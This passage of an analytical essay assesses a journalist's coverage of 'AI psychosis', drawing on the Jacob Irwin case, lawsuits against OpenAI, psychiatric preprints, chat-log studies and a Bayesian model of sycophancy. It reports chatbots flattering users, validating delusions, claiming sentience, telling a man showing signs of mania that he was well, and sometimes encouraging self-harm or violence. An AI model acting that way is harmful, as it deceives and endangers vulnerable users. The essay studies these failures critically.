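Other causes are possible. Irwin had gone through a devastating breakup some months earlier. He is autistic and had no previous diagnosis of serious mental illness, but people can have an undiagnosed predisposition, and a first manic episode can occur without chatbot use. Sleep loss can help trigger mania and is also a symptom of it. ChatGPT later wrote that it had "failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode". This apparent confession is not evidence that the chatbot caused the episode, because Irwin had asked it to report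 what went wrong and, as Futurism noted, it was probably telling him what he wanted to hear.

The exchanges are much better evidence that the product failed than that it caused the man's episode. He described warning signs of mania, and ChatGPT told him he was well. A company can be responsible for that without having caused the illness, just as a pharmacist who gives the wrong advice is at fault even if the patient was already sick. A user's earlier vulnerability also does not excuse a company that knows it has vulnerable users, and with hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, OpenAI had to expect some.

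### OpenAI's changes from August 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model, which was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. The company also began suggesting breaks during long sessions, searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, and letting parents receive alerts if their children showed signs of planning to hurt themselves. An October update was meant to better recognise distress and calm such conversations.

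Outside researchers found improvements in GPT-5. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab took part, said the newer model was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. She also said it could not detect harmful patterns over long conversations, where many of the reported delusions had developed. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT lab found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises but still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

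These changes bear on Wilkins's argument because they show that OpenAI could build a less sycophantic chatbot, so the earlier behavior was avoidable. They also made the product less appealing to some users, who found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within a day of their complaints. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, writing that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

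Duke psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) argued that a safe chatbot would have to be less engaging and less sycophantic, making it "less attractive to users and much less profitable". The October memo fits his claim, but GPT-5 also faced stronger competitors, so the memo isn't enough to determine how much of the pressure came from the safety changes.

### The lawsuits

Irwin sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco, in one of seven suits that the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed in California on November 6, 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Fortune (2025) quoted the related charge that OpenAI had rushed the product out to dominate the market and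 boost engagement.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, put Irwin's case and eleven others under common management. OpenAI supported this, while the Raine family opposed it. The order is purely procedural and makes no finding about whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone. The plaintiffs' petition lists the features they consider defects, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, and heightened sycophancy.

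By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, plaintiffs can win by proving that a defect caused the harm, without proving carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside those rules. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on causation, where the objection about earlier illness will matter most.

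One of the newer cases involves a death after OpenAI's 2025 safety changes. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* profiled Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, made dark statements that deepened Mathias's engagement, and continued the conversation after he expressed suicidal thoughts. If the family proves this, the safety changes did not go far enough.

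On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to raise engagement and build dependency. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their case as a claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions.

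That is close to Wilkins's argument, but the states may not have to prove all of it. A consumer protection case largely concerns what a company told its customers, so a state could win by showing that OpenAI's safety claims were misleading, without proving what made any one person ill.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average reveals little about the few who spend hours on it, and the reported breakdowns mostly involved heavy use.

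Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026) reported a Texas suit in October. A coalition of 42 attorneys general has also sent OpenAI a subpoena, which Etiido Uko of Tom's Hardware described as information-gathering rather than a finding of wrongdoing. OpenAI failed to stop a separate suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That lets the estate try to prove its claims but does not establish them.

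### How much influence Wilkins had

Little of the industry's reaction can be traced to Wilkins. Futurism itself published the clearest follow-ups to his Lewis story, which were Tangermann's tests of ChatGPT and a line in its article on Irwin about an OpenAI investor who appeared to be having a similar breakdown. The July 23 article has no known significant citations or reposts.

Lewis's posts had drawn millions of views without Futurism's help, and the engineers Wilkins quoted were responding to those posts. OpenAI had also noticed the problem before Wilkins wrote about it. Altman and other executives received strange emails from users in March 2025, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was briefing colleagues on protecting vulnerable users in June. The statement OpenAI gave Wilkins in July dated from Futurism's earlier stories.

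Those stories, mainly Harrison Dupré's, probably had more influence, as did The New York Times, whose reporters got information from inside the company. Futurism also interviewed at least one future plaintiff, Kate Fox, who spoke to the site several times. Her husband, Joe Ceccanti, died in August 2025 after repeated breakdowns. Wilkins's contribution was to present the commercial argument to Futurism's readers early, when the best evidence for it was still inside OpenAI.

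## The psychiatric researchers' warning and the later evidence

Wilkins's article on "an international team of 12 researchers" does not name them or their paper. It cites a survey that Common Sense Media announced on July 16, 2025, in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), so he published the article after that date. The researchers' paper is almost certainly *Delusions by design?*, a preprint by the King's College London psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and 11 colleagues. Its 12 authors and three themes match Wilkins's description, and it contains the passage about a "slippery slope" that he quoted.

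A warning from a dozen researchers looked like independent support for Futurism's reporting, but they had taken their cases from the press.

### How the researchers worked

Morrin's team examined news articles from April to June 2025 that described 17 cases in detail, according to *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025). *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of the work, put the number at about 15 and cited reporting by Kashmir Hill and Maggie Harrison Dupré. Wilkins was therefore passing on a psychiatric warning that rested partly on interviews by Dupré, his own colleague, and he did not mention this. Psychiatrists could recognise familiar kinds of delusion in these accounts, but they could not confirm a diagnosis from a news story or correct for reporters' preference for dramatic cases.

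The team found three themes. Some people believed they were on a messianic mission or had uncovered a hidden truth about reality. Some thought the chatbot was sentient or a god, and some took its imitation of human conversation for love.

In several cases, people began by using the chatbot for everyday tasks, came to trust it, and moved on to personal or philosophical questions. The researchers thought it likely that the chatbot's validation then amplified whatever mattered most to each person, which led to more use and more validation. Morrin called the result "a sort of echo chamber for one" in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. Jacob Irwin's chats, which moved from IT problems to faster-than-light travel, fit this pattern well.

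According to the preprint, the slide might go unchecked partly because chatbots seldom ask what a confused message means. They usually read it charitably and carry on, which can make disordered thinking seem coherent. Safeguards may also miss delusional content that builds up slowly, even if they would react to the same content all at once.

Much of the paper proposes safeguards. The main one is a digital safety plan, which a patient writes while well, ideally with a clinician. The plan gives the chatbot a list of themes from the patient's past delusions and early signs of relapse, and permission to intervene gently if they return. It can also include a message from the patient for the chatbot to show if that happens. The researchers also want clinicians to ask patients routinely about AI use, and developers to add reminders that the chatbot is not human, detection of psychotic content, and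 crisis escalation procedures.

A safety plan would suit someone who already knows the risk, but it would not have helped Irwin, who had no previous diagnosis of serious mental illness. It also depends on the chatbot following its instructions throughout a long conversation, when safeguards have tended to be weakest. The researchers themselves called for trials.

### Where Wilkins went further than the paper

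Wilkins reported the three themes accurately and noted that the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed. He also included the paper's point that using a chatbot does not inevitably lead to AI psychosis. Elsewhere he was firmer than the researchers. The wording about "some of these cases" comes from another Futurism article on the same paper.

| Subject | The researchers | Wilkins |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work | A perspective piece that used press cases | A "psychiatric survey" |
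| The slide into fixation | Seen in "some of these cases" | Seen in "all three cases", meaning all three themes |
| People with no earlier vulnerability | "Not clear" whether chatbots can make them psychotic | The risk to "an otherwise healthy person" is not always obvious |

Wilkins and the researchers differed most seriously over healthy people. He treated their risk as real but hard to spot, whereas the researchers did not know whether it existed. His opening went further, describing users "driven to paranoid breaks from reality, religious mania, and even suicide". A year later, Morrin and colleagues still wrote that the evidence pointed to "reinforcement of delusional beliefs rather than induction of de novo schizophrenia", meaning schizophrenia that starts from nothing.

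Wilkins also left out the possible benefits. The researchers suggested that a predictable, unthreatening chatbot might draw some patients' attention away from hostile voices. Wilkins ended by arguing that companies would have to design for practical uses rather than engagement to protect users. The preprint partly blames design that maximises engagement, but the remark that big tech has "never been particularly interested" in changing this is his own.

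Wilkins made a clearer mistake with his figure for teenagers. He wrote that 31 percent of more than 1,000 teens found talking to ChatGPT at least as satisfying as talking to their real-life friends. The percentage is right, but in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) asked about "AI companions", which they described to respondents as digital friends or characters, with Character.AI and Replika as examples. ChatGPT counted only if a teenager used it as a companion.

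Of the 1,060 respondents, 21 percent rated the two kinds of conversation about the same and 10 percent preferred the AI. Wilkins did not mention that 67 percent found the AI less satisfying. The survey also put the question to the 28 percent who had never used a companion, so some of the answers must have been guesses. Harrison Dupré had already distinguished companions from ChatGPT in her report on the survey, *A Staggering Proportion of Teens Say Talking to AI Is Better*. The figure also has little to do with psychosis, since enjoying a conversation with a chatbot is not a symptom.

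### Evidence from conversations and patients

Wilkins had also cited a 2025 Stanford study of therapy chatbots, led by the AI researcher Jared Moore. Moore's team gave chatbots messages from simulated users in distress. The chatbots expressed stigma toward people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. Because the users were simulated, the study could not show how such replies affect patients.

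Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) then studied real users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collecting logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, about four-fifths of them with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of behavior and had a language model label every message. In a sample of 560 labels, the model agreed with human judgments 77.9 percent of the time.

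The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of their messages by one of the paper's counts and more than 80 percent by another. In 37.5 percent of their messages, they attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. These results fit two of Morrin's themes, sentient AI and emotional attachment. One participant first asked for fiction and later came to believe the chatbot was a living version of a character.

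When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged it or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 percent. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent of cases. The paper gives two different figures for how often they encouraged it, 33 percent and 17 percent.

These logs are far better evidence than a few screenshots because they preserve what each side wrote and in what order. But the study had no comparison group, so it did not measure how much chatbots flatter people who never become delusional. The researchers' definition of sycophancy counts summarising what the user has just said, which good therapists also do. Chatbots did this in 36.3 percent of their messages. Some participants had already appeared in news stories, so the study is not fully independent of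 the press cases.

The finding about engagement has a similar limit. After the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues allow that romance may have kept people talking, but also that people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic. Moore was also careful with Harrison Dupré, telling her that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

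Clinical case reports provide the medical history that chat logs lack. Joseph Pierre, whom Wilkins had quoted in the Lewis story, and his colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania. After a long stretch without sleep, she used ChatGPT to look for a digital version of her dead brother and came to believe she could reach him. The chatbot told her she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital with treatment but relapsed months later, after another period of chatbot use and poor sleep.

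Her doctors could both read the conversations and examine her, which no reporter could do with Lewis. But they could not isolate the chatbot's effect, because she had depression and anxiety, took a prescribed stimulant, was grieving, and had barely slept. In August 2026, other clinicians reported on a man in his twenties who became delusional while using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. He had no personal or family history of mental illness. His case weakens the claim that earlier illness is always necessary, although he, like Irwin, may have had an undiagnosed predisposition.

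### How agreement could strengthen a false belief

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the University of Washington, used a mathematical model to ask whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead even an ideal Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian is someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

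Their imaginary user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she states one of the two views, and the more confident she is in a view, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot answers with a piece of evidence, and she updates her belief. An impartial chatbot picks a true finding at random. A sycophantic one picks, or invents, whatever evidence best supports the view she just stated.

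Each piece of evidence is weak. A finding that suggests danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. When the user trusts the chatbot, each such finding multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5. If she starts at even odds and n is the number of findings suggesting danger minus the number suggesting safety, her belief in danger is

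1.5ⁿ / (1 + 1.5ⁿ)

| Net findings suggesting danger | Her belief that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 96% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

Her belief spirals because it influences the chatbot's next reply. At 60 percent confidence that vaccines are dangerous, she is more likely to say so, and a sycophantic chatbot is then more likely to give her another reason to believe it. She counts each reply as new evidence, although it partly reflects her own opinion.

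The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false view. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when just a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. In the other half, the user became sure of the truth, because the chatbot favored neither view and agreed with whichever one she expressed.

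Restricting the chatbot to true findings reduced the problem but did not remove it, since the chatbot could still choose which ones to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped. She could detect a very sycophantic chatbot and learn to discount what it said, but a moderately sycophantic one still misled her more often than an impartial one did.

The model shows that a chatbot's agreement can mislead a user who is neither foolish nor irrational. It explains less about where strange beliefs come from. If the user began by giving the false view a 1 in 10,000 chance, she would need 35 net confirmations, instead of 12, to become 99 percent sure of it. She would also rarely start moving toward it, because she would almost always state the true view and the chatbot would agree with that. The model therefore fits someone like Lewis, who by his own account already had a suspicion, better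 than someone who had none.

It also leaves out sleep, as well as friends and every other source of information. The user would change her mind if enough contrary evidence reached her, so her false certainty is not a delusion in the clinical sense.

In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) offered a broader account that they called the "amplification spiral". It combines sycophancy with chatbots' tendency to mirror a user's language and generate highly personal content. Harrison Dupré (2026) explained in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* that mirroring can build trust. Personal content can then make a general idea seem to be about the user, and sycophancy leaves it unchallenged. Lewis's containment file had all three features. Two of the three authors had also worked on the 2025 preprint, and they present the account as a framework for further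 research, which is a more tentative claim than the one in Futurism's headline.

Experiments remain scarce. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. The seventh, *The Psychogenic Machine*, found that chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user only hinted at. McGill University cautions in an overview that many papers in the field are still preprints. The published tests also largely involve models that companies have since replaced, so their failure rates should not be applied to chatbots in use at the end of 2026. Moore's logs include some conversations with GPT-5, which still showed sycophancy, but too few for a fair comparison with GPT-4o.

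### How common it is

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate does not measure how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed.

Some users would have psychosis or mania in any given week if chatbots did not exist. The World Health Organization has put schizophrenia alone at about 1 in 300 people. At that rate, 800 million users would include some 2.7 million people with the illness, and if a fifth of them showed signs of it in a week's messages, that would account for about 530,000. The fifth is invented for illustration, but nobody has published the real figure. What the 560,000 means depends on the rate among similar people who do not use ChatGPT:

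| Assumed rate without ChatGPT | Expected number among 800 million | OpenAI's figure compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 240,000 | 320,000 more |
| 0.07% | 560,000 | The same |
| 0.10% | 800,000 | 240,000 fewer |

Even an excess would not prove that ChatGPT was the cause, since people who are becoming manic may stay up all night and write to a chatbot more. A match would not rule out harm either, because ChatGPT could make existing delusions worse without increasing the number of people affected.

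Automatic detection adds another uncertainty. Moore's team checked every message that their language model had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82 of 133. OpenAI used different methods, but even a low error rate matters when the signal is this rare. Wrongly flagging 0.05 percent of healthy users would produce about 400,000 false cases.

Hospital records avoid some of these problems. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reported on a study at one large medical center, where 61 percent of the cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. That suggests that the problem is not confined to patients with a long history of illness. The figure would be more informative if compared with the share of first episodes among the center's other psychosis patients. People in a first episode may also have had milder symptoms for months beforehand.

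For his August 2025 essay *In Search of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked more than 4,000 readers whether anyone close to them had been affected. From their answers, he estimated that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people are affected each year, depending on how strictly a case is defined. His readers are not typical of the public, and they could report only what they had noticed. If his rates held for 800 million people, there would be between 8,000 and 80,000 cases a year, far more than journalists have found.

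### The sceptics and the dispute over the name

Alexander did not deny that the cases were real, but he argued that many of the people involved had already been psychotic or were becoming manic, and that others were better described as cranks. People with odd theories have always existed, and most of them are not ill. Chatbots now give them a companion that takes their theories seriously, which they used to lack. This is a useful correction to press accounts that treat every strange belief as psychosis. But chatbots still do harm on this account, because a companion that agrees at any hour may lead someone with a private odd belief to lose a job or a marriage.

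Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, objected that people with psychosis have long built books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions, and that chatbots are the latest example. As early as 1919, psychiatrists were describing patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them.

Augustin and colleagues replied that a chatbot can help construct the delusion. A patient who thinks the radio is sending messages has to supply their meaning, whereas ChatGPT wrote Lewis's file for him and gave him a name in it. The chat logs support this reply because they show chatbots adding new claims. Carlbring and Andersson partly agree, as they also think sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking.

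The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis, about two years before the first widely read press reports. His prediction makes it less likely that journalists invented the pattern, though it does not show how often the pattern occurs.

Many clinicians who accept the danger still object to the term "AI psychosis". Morrin said the cases his team studied had clear signs of delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought seen in a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. Moore and colleagues chose "AI delusions" because it describes a symptom without implying a diagnosis. Morrin's team removed "psychosis" from the title of a later version of their paper, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues).

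The narrower name, "AI delusions," also has a drawback because it would leave out the mania in a case like Irwin's. "AI psychosis" is also the phrase frightened families are likely to search for. "AI-associated delusions" is the better choice in research, where a loose label could lead one study to include people with eccentric beliefs and another to include only hospital patients.
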